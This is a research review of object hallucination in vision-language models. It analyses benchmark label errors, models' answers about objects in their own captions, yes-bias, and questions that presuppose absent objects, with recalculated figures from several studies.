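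A fixed vocabulary has the opposite effect, because hallucinated objects outside it go uncounted. Of the 85 absent objects in Qwen3-VL's AMBER captions, 47 were outside the benchmark's official vocabulary, as were 18 of the 75 in LLaVA-1.5's. False alarms raise the measured error rate of captions, whereas missed objects mainly lower the count of hallucinations rather than the rate, since real objects outside the vocabulary also go uncounted.

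Miscounts can also make a model appear to contradict itself when it hasn't. Suppose a caption mentions an orange cat and CHAIR records a hallucinated orange. If a researcher then asks the model whether there is an orange in the image, it will correctly answer "No", but it will look as if the model has denied its own hallucination. Studies of self-asking that rely on CHAIR's counts will therefore overstate how often models contradict themselves.

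### Wrong labels

POPE doesn't require interpreting captions, but it still depends on COCO's labels. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people check the labels for all 500 of POPE's photographs and, for each question, agree on a correct answer or mark it as ambiguous.

| Original label | Wrong (%) | Ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| Absent, random selection | 0.3 | 1.3 |
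| Absent, popular selection | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Absent, adversarial selection | 2.2 | 7.3 |

Many false "present" labels came from similar objects, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle. Objects wrongly labelled absent, such as people in the background, were often hard to see. A typical ambiguous case was a teddy bear, which some annotators had counted as a bear.

Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth by F1, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The smaller model was more likely to answer "Yes", and the original labels counted that answer as correct when the question was whether the scooter was a motorcycle. The larger model lost points for correctly answering "No". Under the new labels, its recall rose from 83.1% to 93.4% and its F1 from 88.7 to 94.1.

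Correcting the labels nearly doubled most models' false "Yes" answers on the random questions, from 60 to 111 for InternVL2.5-26B. The correction moved about 140 questions from "present" to "absent", and the model must have said "Yes" to at least 51 of those, compared with 60 of the original 1,500 absent objects. The mislabelled questions included some of the hardest in the benchmark, and a wrong "Yes" to them had been scored as correct. On the adversarial questions, false "Yes" answers fell slightly because some objects labelled absent were in the photographs.

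On balance, the old POPE labels made LLaVA-1.5's answers look worse than they were. Wang and Lai found that its F1 rose from 85.8 to 90.6 with the corrected labels. Correcting POPE but not the caption scores would therefore widen the apparent lead of answers over captions.

Label errors can account for most of the mistakes counted against a strong system. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions from a single view of the image and sends others on for further checking. Under POPE's original labels, 234 of the single-view answers were wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of those were right, 41 were ambiguous and 56 were still wrong. The system presumably answers the easier questions from a single view, so the proportion may not hold for all of its answers.

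The same errors make it harder to judge whether a model's internal signals can identify its mistakes. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one version of the system, the AUROC of *SpecLook*'s main reliability score rose from 0.81 to 0.90 when the labels changed.

Caption scoring depends on the same COCO labels, though CHAIR also accepts objects mentioned in human-written captions. Scoring errors can help or hurt a model. A model that calls the scooter a motorcycle gets credit for a real object, while one that correctly mentions a person in the background may be marked as hallucinating. In a self-asking study, the second model would probably also answer "Yes" when asked about the person. The study would then record an affirmed hallucination, although the model was right both times.

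## Asking a model about its own caption

Self-asking directly measures how often a model contradicts itself by asking it whether the objects in its own caption are present in the image. Published rates range from almost zero to 62% of hallucinated objects. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted and how they asked the questions.

### An early check that found almost no contradictions

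In 2023, Li and colleagues tested whether answers to POPE's questions reflect what a model perceives by comparing them with the model's captions. InstructBLIP answered "No" about 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "No" about 1,445, five of which appeared in its captions. InstructBLIP answered "Yes" about all 664 objects that its captions mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034. Li and colleagues concluded that the answers are a reliable guide to what a model perceives.

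The first pair of figures is weak evidence of consistency. Both totals are close to the number of "No" answers the models gave to POPE's 3,000 random questions (about 1,350 each). Most of the correct "No" answers concern objects that don't belong in the scene, and a caption would hardly ever mention such an object, however inconsistent the model was.

The second pair is more relevant, but short captions could explain InstructBLIP's perfect score. Its eight-word captions had a 2.6% error rate in the same paper's CHAIR tests. At that rate, 664 mentions would include about 17 hallucinated objects. InstructBLIP apparently affirmed them all, but 17 errors from short captions are weak evidence of what it would do with a long description.

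MiniGPT-4 may have contradicted its own captions more often, since it failed to affirm 73 of its captioned objects, or 7%. Li and colleagues measured its CHAIR_I at 6.7% to 9.2%, and at that rate its 1,034 mentions would include 69 to 95 hallucinated objects. The 73 could therefore include most of its hallucinations, although the paper doesn't report how many of the 73 were absent from the photographs. It is also unclear how this count fits with the five denied objects found in the other direction. Some replies may have contained neither "Yes" nor "No", or the two counts may cover different questions.

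### Denials among all the objects in a caption

Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, used much longer captions. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 images in detail, with a limit of 512 tokens, and had a text-only language model list the objects in each description. When they then asked LLaVA-1.5 about every listed object, it answered "No" about 10% of the time.

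To judge which reply was right, Sun and colleagues ran three image-recognition programs that accept any object name and combined their confidence scores into a probability that the object was present. Their formula gives 15% if all three scores are zero and 99% if all three are at their maximum. The objects that LLaVA-1.5 denied tended to have lower probabilities than those it affirmed. The denials therefore agreed with the programs more often than the captions did, but this doesn't establish how often a denial was correct.

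*Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, which uses a model's denials as a training signal, reports a manual check of 100 questions for each of two models. When LLaVA-1.5 denied that an object from its own caption was in the image, it was right 94% of the time, and when it confirmed one, it was right 97% of the time. Its answers about attributes and relations were less reliable, with 74% to 82% correct.

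Dividing a hundred questions among three subjects and two possible answers leaves few in each group. If there were 17 "No" answers about objects, for example, 94% correct would mean one mistake.

Together, these two studies give a rough estimate of how often LLaVA-1.5 answers "No" when asked about an object it hallucinated. For every 1,000 objects in its captions, it would answer "No" for 100, of which 94 were hallucinated, and "Yes" for 900, of which 27 were hallucinated. It would therefore answer "No" for 94 of the 121 hallucinated objects, or 78%. But this estimate depends heavily on the finding that "Yes" is right 97% of the time. If it were right only 90% of the time, which such a small sample can hardly rule out, the share would fall to 51%.

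### Denials among hallucinated objects

Chen and colleagues, who reported the clock example, measured this share more directly. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption 500 COCO photographs, used CHAIR to find the hallucinated objects and asked the model about each one. Whenever it answered "No", they deleted the object from the caption. CHAIR_I fell from 14.3% to 9.3%, and CHAIR_S from 49.0% to 36.0%.

They don't give the share of hallucinated objects that the model denied, but it follows from these figures. Let h be the hallucinated share before the deletions, h′ the share afterwards and d the fraction denied. The deletions reduce the number of hallucinated mentions and the total number of mentions alike, so

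h′ = h(1 − d) ÷ (1 − hd)

and therefore

d = (h − h′) ÷ (h(1 − h′)) = 0.050 ÷ (0.143 × 0.907) = 0.39

Of 1,000 mentions, 143 would be hallucinated. Deleting 55 of them leaves 88 out of 945, or 9.3%. LLaVA-1.5 thus denied about 39% of its hallucinated mentions and affirmed about 61%. The fall in CHAIR_S means that only about a quarter of the faulty captions (13 of every 49) lost all their hallucinated objects. In the rest, the model affirmed at least one.

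Wang and Lai got higher figures from a similar question. Each time a caption mentioned an object for the first time, they gave the model only the photograph and the question "Is there a *X* in this image?" They didn't wait for a written answer, but read the probabilities of the next token, adding up the different spellings of each word:

P(yes) = p("Yes") ÷ (p("Yes") + p("No"))

A P(yes) below 0.5 counted as a denial. An AUROC measured how well P(yes) separated the real objects in the captions from the hallucinated ones.

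| Model | Photographs | Hallucinated objects denied (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | COCO | 62 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER | 58 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | COCO | 62 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | AMBER | 44 | 0.95 |

These results come from 1,000 COCO and 160 AMBER photographs, and results on a separate set of test photographs were similar. Two other models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, had AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.95.

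Qwen3-VL denied the fewest hallucinated objects on AMBER, yet its AUROC there is the highest in the table. This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. Qwen3-VL is so confident about most real objects that computer arithmetic rounded P(yes) to exactly 1 for 55% of its AMBER mentions. A hallucinated object with a P(yes) of 0.99 would rank below all of those, even though the model would still answer "Yes".

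However, many affirmed hallucinations had the same P(yes) as real objects, so the doubt doesn't identify every error. When Wang and Lai grouped LLaVA-1.5's COCO answers into narrow ranges of P(yes), the AUROC within a range was only 0.50 to 0.77. They could identify more of the affirmed hallucinations by using the model's internal states.

The 62% for Qwen3-VL on COCO is probably too high. It relies on CHAIR's official counts, and 29% of the hallucinations that CHAIR counted in Wang and Lai's test captions were miscounts, like the colour "orange". If the same proportion holds for the photographs in the table, and Qwen3-VL denied all the miscounted objects, then of every 100 counted hallucinations, 71 were real and it denied 33 of those, or 46%, which is close to its AMBER figure. The correction hardly changes LLaVA-1.5's result, since only 2% of its counted hallucinations were miscounts.

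### Why the figures differ

In *VOPE*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models several tasks based on 5,000 COCO photographs, including writing a caption and writing a story. They then asked each model "Is there a/an…in the image?" about every object it had mentioned, whether real or hallucinated.

They report the share of objects that each model denied, the share of those denials that were wrong and the share of its "Yes" answers that were wrong. These figures are enough to calculate how often each model denied hallucinated objects and how often it denied real ones. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, denied 15.2% of the objects in its captions. Of those denials, 43.6% were wrong, as were 7.3% of its "Yes" answers. For every 1,000 objects, that makes 86 correct denials, 66 wrong denials, 786 correct "Yes" answers and 62 wrong ones. So 148 of every 1,000 objects were hallucinated, and the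 model denied 58% of them. The other 852 were real, and it denied 8% of those. The table gives the same calculation for all eight models.

| Model | Captions: hallucinated objects denied (%) | Captions: real objects denied (%) | Stories: absent objects denied (%) | Stories: real objects denied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 37 | 4 | 39 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 17 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5 | 44 | 6 | 69 | 11 |
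| InternVL3.5 | 44 | 6 | 71 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 58 | 8 | 79 | 14 |
| Qwen3-VL | 57 | 7 | 82 | 16 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 43 | 3 | 61 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 | 29 | 1 | 63 | 6 |

LLaVA-1.5 denied 37% of the hallucinated objects in its captions but only 14% of all the objects, because most of the objects it mentioned were real. This difference in denominator explains most of the apparent conflict between Sun and colleagues' 10% and the 39% from Chen and colleagues' data. In those data, the hallucinated objects that the model denied made up only 5.5% of all mentions. If LLaVA-1.5 had also denied 4% of the real objects, as it did in Long and colleagues' study, it would have denied about 9% of everything in its captions.

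Wang and Lai's figure for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO is 62%. The denominator doesn't explain why this is higher than the 39%, since both are shares of hallucinated objects. Wang and Lai counted each object once, whereas CHAIR_I counts repeated mentions. If LLaVA-1.5 tends to repeat the objects it later affirms, the 39% would be too low as a share of distinct objects. But to explain the whole gap, LLaVA-1.5 would have to mention each affirmed hallucination about two and a half times as often, on average, as each denied one, which seems unlikely.

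The wording of the question is a more likely cause, because it can change the answers a great deal. Long and colleagues also tried a stricter wording, "Is the…physically depicted in the provided image?" If the captions were the same both times, this raised the share of hallucinated objects that LLaVA-1.5 denied from 37% to 56%, and the share of real objects it denied from 4% to 20%. For Qwen3-VL, both shares fell, from 57% to 53% for hallucinated objects and from 7% to 3% for real ones.

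Qwen3.5 normally reasons in writing before it answers. Wang and Lai found that its AUROC was about 0.80 with this chat setting on and at least 0.93 with it off. They read the probabilities immediately after the question, where a model in this mode would normally begin to reason rather than answer, so the lower score probably doesn't mean that reasoning makes the model worse at recognising objects.

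Thus, LLaVA-1.5 denied its hallucinations at varying rates in these studies, but it affirmed at least a third of them under every wording of the question.

### Real objects that a model denies

Chen and colleagues asked only about hallucinated objects, so a model that always answered "No" would have removed every hallucination and seemed to have perfect judgement. The columns for real objects in the table above show how large this problem is in practice.

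A general tendency to answer "No" explains some of the differences between models. Across the eight models, those that denied more of the hallucinated objects in their captions also tended to deny more of the real ones (the rank correlation is 0.95). Qwen2.5-VL denied 58% of its hallucinated objects and Gemma 3 denied 29%, but Gemma 3 denied only 1% of the real ones, so the gap doesn't establish that Qwen2.5-VL detects its own errors better.

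Each of the eight models, however, was at least seven times as likely to deny a hallucinated object as a real one. Wang and Lai's results agree with this. Across two sets of photographs, four models denied between 1% and 9% of the real objects in their captions.

Long and colleagues draw a gloomier conclusion, that most models do badly at judging the objects they have imagined. They base it on the share of denials that are wrong, which is 43.6% for Qwen2.5-VL's captions. But the objects wrongly denied are in the photograph, so the model didn't imagine them. In one of their examples, a story mentions books on a windowsill, and Qwen2.5-VL denies the books when asked, although they are there. That is a real error, but it is less common than the 43.6% suggests. The captions contain nearly six times as many real objects as hallucinated ones, so wrongly denying 8% of the real objects produces almost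 as many denials as rightly denying 58% of the hallucinated ones.

Mistakes in COCO's labels may also make the denials look less accurate than they are. By those labels, 81% of the denials for LLaVA-1.5's captions were right, while *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* reports 94% from a check by hand. Neuhaus and Hein's corrections to POPE show that some objects labelled as present are absent, so a correct denial can count as an error. The hand check was small, so chance could also account for some of the difference.

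Self-asking is least reliable towards the end of a caption, where hallucinations are most frequent, and real objects become harder to confirm there. When Wang and Lai rejected the 35% of mentions with the lowest P(yes), they removed between 5% and 18% of the real objects in the first fifth of the mentions, depending on the model and the photographs, and between 30% and 50% in the last fifth. The AUROC was also lower in the last fifth than in the first in every case. A caption tends to start with the main subject and finish with minor details, so the later objects may be smaller or less distinct.

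### Objects invented for a story

A story may include things that aren't in the picture, so denying them afterwards isn't a contradiction. In one of Long and colleagues' examples, a model wrote about a black car crossing a shallow river as the sun went down. When they asked whether there was a sun in the image, it correctly answered "No". Stories are a useful comparison because they show how a model answers after writing text that called for invention.

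Seven of the eight models denied a clearly larger share of absent objects after a story than after a caption. LLaVA-1.5 was the exception, at 39% and 37%. The number of objects behind these percentages is more revealing. For three of the models, over the same 5,000 photographs, the counts were:

| Model | Absent objects affirmed, captions → stories | Absent objects denied, captions → stories |
|---|---|---|
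| LLaVA-1.5 | 3,405 → 3,627 | 2,037 → 2,345 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 810 → 739 | 1,121 → 2,830 |
| Gemma 3 | 1,554 → 1,235 | 622 → 2,122 |

Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 mentioned many more absent objects in stories than in captions, but the number they affirmed was slightly lower after a story than after a caption. The entire increase came from objects they denied.

One explanation is that models mention absent objects for two reasons. A model mistakes some objects for part of the picture, and it would mention these in a caption or a story and affirm them later. It adds others because they fit the text it is writing, and it denies these once it no longer has to continue that text. On this view, when a model denies an object from its own caption, it had invented that object as it would in a story, although the user wanted a description. Missing labels could also produce part of this pattern, because a real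 but unlabelled object will tend to count as an affirmed hallucination after either task.

The hallucinated objects that models affirmed tended to suit the photograph better than those they denied. Long and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well each absent object suited its photograph, on a scale from 1 to 3. GPT-4o agreed moderately with human raters, not much less than two groups of humans agreed with each other. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, 60% of the affirmed hallucinations got the top rating, compared with 40% of the denied ones. For Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 90% and 53%. The difference was in the same direction for all six models with published ratings.

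Asking about an object therefore seems to catch the hallucinations that suit the scene least. This counts against the view that a question frees the model from guesses based on which objects usually appear together. If that were the main effect, one would expect the model to deny mainly the most typical objects. Missing labels and miscounted words weaken this objection, since an unlabelled object will usually suit the scene and a miscounted "orange" often won't.

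### Would any second question do as well?

When a model is asked about objects it hallucinated in its own caption, its answers have a built-in advantage over the caption. Researchers select these objects because the caption got them wrong, so the caption scores zero on them by definition and the answers cannot score lower.

Suppose a model is unsure whether an image contains a clock. There is none, but the model reports one 40% of the time, whether it is captioning the image or answering a question about it. If the two replies are independent, then in 60% of the cases where its caption mentioned a clock, the model will answer "No" when later asked if there is one. It will seem to catch most of its hallucinated clocks, even though its answers are no more accurate than its captions.

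Some of this appears to happen in practice. Long and colleagues seem to have generated their main captions with random draws from the model's probabilities, but they also ran LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token. Hallucinated objects that the model affirmed when asked made up 18% of the mentioned objects in both runs. Those it denied made up 11% with random draws and 6% with greedy decoding, so their share of all hallucinated objects fell from 37% to 25%. Random draws therefore seem to add errors that the model denies when asked, although randomness in its answers may also have contributed.

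Greedy decoding doesn't fully remove the problem, because a slightly different request can still produce a different caption. Some of the errors in the first caption will appear only with the original wording of the request.

AUROC is a better test than the share of denials because it also takes the real objects into account. If the second reply differed from the first only at random, it would reject real and hallucinated objects equally often and score 0.5. The AUROCs for self-asking are far above that, but they need to be compared with those of other ways of checking the same captions. Chen and colleagues at Princeton, a different group from the one that reported the clock, tested two on captions of 5,000 COCO photographs. The first scored each object by the probability the model gave the word as it wrote it. The second used the word's position in the caption and rated later words as more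 suspect.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, ran something closer to a control. They asked LLaVA-1.5 to "Describe any element of the image with only one word or phrase" and looked up the probability it gave each captioned object as the reply. This second query includes no earlier caption text, but it is a request for a description rather than a yes/no question.

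| How each captioned object gets its score | AUROC, LLaVA-1.5-7B | AUROC, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word in the caption (Chen and colleagues, Princeton) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Position in the caption (Chen and colleagues, Princeton) | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Probability as a one-word description (Liu and colleagues) | 0.85 | not tested |
| P(yes) when asked (Wang and Lai) | 0.90 | 0.94 |

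The caption's own probabilities perform worst, but the comparison is biased against them. A word appears in the caption only if the model assigned it a high probability at that point, so the test mostly excludes objects to which the model assigned low probabilities.

Self-asking also beats position, by a wide margin for Qwen3-VL and a smaller one for LLaVA-1.5. The Qwen3-VL margin may be somewhat too large, because the Princeton group removed words like "orange" from its counts, whereas Wang and Lai used the official counts. Each "orange" the model denied would have raised Wang and Lai's AUROC.

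In Liu and colleagues' tests, the one-word request had an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.69 for the probability in the caption. They see this as evidence that the model can check its objects once there is no earlier text to mislead it. If so, the advantage of self-asking may come more from starting afresh than from the yes/no form. But the one-word request is an imperfect control because it favours whatever is most prominent in the picture, so a small but real cup would get a low score. Its AUROC is also barely higher than that of position in the caption alone, and prominent objects tend to come early.

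To test the effect of the earlier text, Wang and Lai repeated their question with the original request and the caption up to that object placed before it. Only 14% to 24% of the denials changed to "Yes", and the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03. The missing text was therefore not the main reason for the denials. This test changed the format of the conversation as well as its content, and the input still ended with a direct question about the object.

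A fuller control would be to have the model write a second caption of the same length, using a reworded prompt or a new random sample, and count how many of the first caption's real and hallucinated objects reappear. None of these studies includes that comparison. If the second caption dropped hallucinated objects as selectively as the model's yes/no answers rejected them, there would be no reason to attribute that selectivity to the yes/no format.

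The same bias would favour captions if the test began with the model's answers. A researcher who collected a model's wrong "Yes" answers and then looked for those objects in its captions would find that the captions did not mention many of them.

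## Saying yes to objects the caption leaves out

LLaVA-1.3, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, wrote fairly accurate captions but was very poor at answering whether an object was present. When Kaul and colleagues asked it to describe COCO photographs, 80.5% of the objects it mentioned were there, compared with 68.1% for LLaVA-1.5. When they asked it about all 80 categories in every photograph, it said "Yes" to 99.2% of the objects that were present, but only 7.7% of its "Yes" answers were right.

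The earlier formula for base rates gives the share of absent objects that LLaVA-1.3 affirmed:

f = 0.992 × 0.923/0.077 × 2.9/77.1 = 0.45

On POPE's harder questions, where precision was 58.0% and recall 98.4%, the share was 0.984 × 0.42/0.58, or 71%. The same formula gives 0.6% for the captions. For an average photograph, these rates work out as follows:

| LLaVA-1.3 | Present objects (2.9 per photograph) | Absent objects (77.1 per photograph) |
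|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the caption | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Affirmed when asked | 2.9 | 34 |

### Omission and denial

As with the microwave in the kitchen example, LLaVA-1.3's captions do not contradict its answers about those 34 objects, because captions omit much of what is in a picture. The nine models that Wang and colleagues tested on AMBER left out between 33% and 51% of the labelled objects. Qwen3.5-9B, which Wang and Lai tested in 2026, still left out 24%. Some of these omissions are due to caption length. When Wang and colleagues cut captions off at different points, the longer versions covered more of the real objects but were also more likely to contain a hallucinated one.

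A caption's omission of an object is weaker evidence that the object is absent than a "No" when the model is asked about it. In Kaul and colleagues' exhaustive test, LLaVA-1.5's captions left out 39% of the present objects and 98.9% of the absent ones, so an omission was about 2.5 times as likely for an absent object. When asked directly, the model answered "No" for 14.3% of the present objects and 97.7% of the absent ones, so a "No" was nearly seven times as likely for an absent object.

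Even so, LLaVA-1.3's omissions are too selective to be the ordinary gaps in a summary. It answered yes for nearly all the present objects and mentioned about 65% of them in its captions. If it had mentioned the same share of the absent objects it answered yes for, its captions would have averaged about 22 of them each, but they averaged at most 0.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair because captions favour prominent objects and an absent object cannot be prominent, but that could hardly account for a gap between 65% and about 1%. When writing captions, LLaVA-1.3 must have used information about the image that had little effect on its answers.

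The original LLaVA shows the same pattern on AMBER, where annotators listed absent objects that a model is likely to hallucinate. These made up 5.5% of the objects mentioned in LLaVA's captions. When asked directly whether the listed objects were present, LLaVA said no for only 4.4% of them.

The two percentages have different denominators, but they can be roughly converted. Wang and Lai counted 3,334 real objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions of AMBER's 1,004 photographs, at a coverage of 51.7%, so a photograph has about 6.4 labelled objects. LLaVA had a coverage of 51% and a CHAIR of 11.5%, so it mentioned about 3.7 objects per caption. Of these, 5.5%, or 0.2 per caption, were on the list of likely mistakes. That list has 4.9 objects per photograph, so LLaVA's captions mentioned about 4% of them. The table gives estimates calculated the same way for four other models.

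| Model | Listed absent objects mentioned in captions (%, estimated) | Listed absent objects affirmed when asked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 4 | 95.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 10 | 90.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 11 | 33.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 3 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4V | 2 | 10.4 |

The share of wrong "Yes" answers fell by 67 percentage points from LLaVA to LLaVA-1.5, while the captions changed very little. All five models said "Yes" to more of these objects than they mentioned in their captions. That alone does not make them inconsistent, because they were asked about every object on the list, while a caption covers only a few.

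### Why early models said yes

Yes bias was common in 2023. Of the five models Li and colleagues tested on POPE, three (LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl and MultiModal-GPT) answered "Yes" to 95% to 100% of the questions. Their answers to the random questions, which include objects unrelated to the scene, imply that they answered "Yes" for at least 91% of the absent objects.

The usual explanation is that the training data contained too few questions with the answer "No". Liu and colleagues gave roughly this reason for the original LLaVA, and Wang and colleagues recommend adding more negative answers. LLaVA's training data may have had few of them because GPT-4 wrote it from text alone, using COCO's labels for what was in each photograph. A writer with a list of the objects present will probably ask mostly about those.

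MiniGPT-4 is a partial exception. According to Li and colleagues, its instruction data came only from image captions, so it presumably saw few yes/no questions at that stage. But it answered "Yes" to only 55% of the random questions and 67% of the adversarial ones. So a shortage of "No" answers in training doesn't always produce an extreme bias. Training on many questions about present objects may do more harm than training on no questions.

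Wang and colleagues also suggest that the content of a question, which names the object, misleads the model. But naming the object cannot be the whole cause, because the questions named the objects for both LLaVA-1.3 and LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-1.5 said yes to only 20% of POPE's absent objects, compared with 71% for LLaVA-1.3.

Kaul and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.3 with lists of present and absent objects, as they had with LLaVA-1.5, and the results support the explanation based on training data. On POPE, the model said yes to 71% of absent objects before retraining and 17% after, while its recall fell from 98.4% to 82.5%. Its captions changed much less. Averaged over categories, their precision rose from 79.9% to 86.2% and their recall from 65.3% to 67.0%. The list that the model wrote before each reply could explain some of the change in its answers.

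The correction also made the model say no too often. On the exhaustive questions, the retrained model affirmed only 50.4% of the present objects, fewer than the 67% it mentioned in its captions. If Kaul and colleagues averaged both figures in the same way, the model must have denied some objects that it had correctly mentioned.

### How much of the bias remains

Newer models no longer say "Yes" to nearly everything, but many still do so for absent objects that would suit the scene. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, tested five models with a benchmark called HalluScope. For each of 3,000 COCO photographs, they asked about one present object, one random absent object and one plausible absent object. To choose the plausible one, they scored each object *o* by how often it appears with the objects *i* in the photograph, compared with what chance would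 produce:

score(o) = Σᵢ log( p(o, i) ÷ (p(o) × p(i)) )

They then took the highest-scoring absent object. For one photograph of a baseball game, the present object was a baseball bat, the random object was a statue, and the plausible object was a baseball cap.

| Model | "Yes" to present objects (%) | "Yes" to random absent objects (%) | "Yes" to plausible absent objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 8.9 | 45.4 |
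| Molmo-7B | 97.5 | 14.4 | 38.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 5.9 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 2.8 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 2.1 | 13.2 |

On an equal mix of present and random absent objects, these models would say "Yes" between 47% and 56% of the time, compared with 95% for the original LLaVA on POPE's random questions. Even in 2023, some models said "Yes" less often than was correct. In Wang and colleagues' breakdown of AMBER answers, Qwen-VL said "Yes" 42% of the time and GPT-4V 40%, while the figures imply that half of the right answers were "Yes".

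In the third column, InternVL3.5, a 2025 model, answered yes for about a third of the plausible absent objects. Xie and colleagues found lower rates, 11% to 17%, for objects that often appear together, so the figure depends on how researchers choose the objects.

Khayatan and colleagues attribute these errors to the models' knowledge of which objects go together. They argue that vision is no longer the main problem because the models do well on present and random objects. But poor vision could still cause errors on plausible objects without affecting the random ones. A model can reject a statue at a baseball game from a general impression of the scene, while rejecting a baseball cap may require looking closely at someone's head.

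Some of the objects labelled absent may be in the photographs. Khayatan and colleagues checked for them with automatic detectors and had a vision-language model decide the doubtful cases, which could favour models that make mistakes similar to that model's. But label errors alone are unlikely to explain a rate of 35% or 45%, because another model affirmed only 13% of the same objects.

### Questions that take the object for granted

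Models make many more mistakes when a question assumes the absent object is there. Khayatan and colleagues also asked each model about a detail of the plausible absent object, such as "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" A language model then judged whether the reply rejected the assumption.

| Model | Denied the object when asked directly (%) | Rejected the assumption (%) | Did the first but not the second (%, at least) |
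|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.6 | 6.3 | 48 |
| Molmo-7B | 61.2 | 29.1 | 32 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86.8 | 59.3 | 27 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.9 | 41.6 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.5 | 64.8 | 17 |

The last column follows from the other two. LLaVA-1.5 denied that the object was present in 54.6% of the photographs and rejected the assumption in only 6.3%, so in at least 48% it denied the object's presence but did not challenge a question about its details. This is closer to a real contradiction than answering "Yes" about an object that the caption left out.

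The assumption may not be the only reason for the drop. A question about a logo also calls for a different kind of answer, because "No" is not a natural reply to it. A cleaner test would keep the yes/no form and add only a false statement that the object is there.

Khayatan and colleagues' training experiments suggest that accepting a false assumption and saying "Yes" too readily are separate problems. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on pairs of replies to make it more likely to give the one that matched the image. Their method used 20,000 such pairs, including replies to presence questions and to questions with true and false assumptions. They compared it with an earlier method, Antidote, using the settings that worked best in their tests. The last column below gives the score on a separate benchmark, CP-Bench, for questions that correctly assume an object is present.

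| LLaVA-1.5-7B | "Yes" to present objects (%) | Plausible absent objects denied (%) | False assumptions rejected (%) | Score on true assumptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 94.9 | 58.5 | 5.9 | 100 |
| After Antidote | 94.9 | 53.9 | 81.8 | 70.5 |
| After Khayatan and colleagues' method | 87.4 | 76.5 | 83.5 | 75.5 |

After training with Antidote, the model rejected most false assumptions but became slightly worse at saying no when asked directly about plausible objects that were absent. Khayatan and colleagues' method improved the model on both tasks, but it then recognised fewer of the objects that were present. The last column suggests that both versions of the model also learned to reject true assumptions.

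Qwen2-VL's direct answers were better to begin with, and Khayatan and colleagues' method changed their scores by at most about two points. With the method, the model rejected 80.4% of false assumptions, up from 58.0%, but its score on true ones fell from 88.0% to 75.3%.

Seth, Manocha and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models*, tried a wider range of requests that assume an object is present. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered that there was no person in a picture, but when asked to describe where the person was, it replied that a person was standing near a yellow car. Their benchmark, HALLUCINOGEN, pairs 3,000 COCO objects with 15 prompts each. Five ask where the object is, five about its surroundings, and five what would change if someone removed it. The second half of the benchmark uses chest X-rays.

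Seth and colleagues tested 11 models, including Google's Gemini, and report that most performed close to random guessing on most of the prompts. The replies were not necessarily random, because a model that went along with every request would also score 50% if half of the objects in the test were present. Prompting the models to reason step by step increased hallucination.

The scoring may exaggerate the problem for some prompts. A program counted a reply as accepting the object unless it contained a negative word such as "no" or "not". Suppose a model is asked what would happen if someone removed the car from a picture that has no car. It might reply that only the child and the table would remain. That is true of the picture and makes no clear claim about a car, but the program would count it as a hallucination. Seth and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the replies, and its judgments generally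 agreed closely with the program's, so such cases may be uncommon.

### More insistent wording

There is less evidence that an insistent tone makes models report absent objects. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, made 800 synthetic images and gave each one five prompts, from a neutral question to a forceful demand. They tested nine open models. Some of the rates of hallucination were:

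| Model | Mildest prompt (%) | Most forceful prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 38.6 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.1 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.4 | 37.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 1.5 | 0.1 |

InternVL2.5-8B stayed between 14.1% and 14.6% throughout. Gemma 4 did worst at the middle level, with 13.5%.

However, only 200 of the 800 images test for absent objects. The rest show a badge or clock that can't be read. For these, the mildest prompt asks whether the name or time is clearly visible, while the others tell the model to write it out, so the task changes along with the tone. Jiang and colleagues report that several models hardly ever hallucinated on the presence questions, whatever the tone. Most of the increase in the table may therefore come from the reading tasks.

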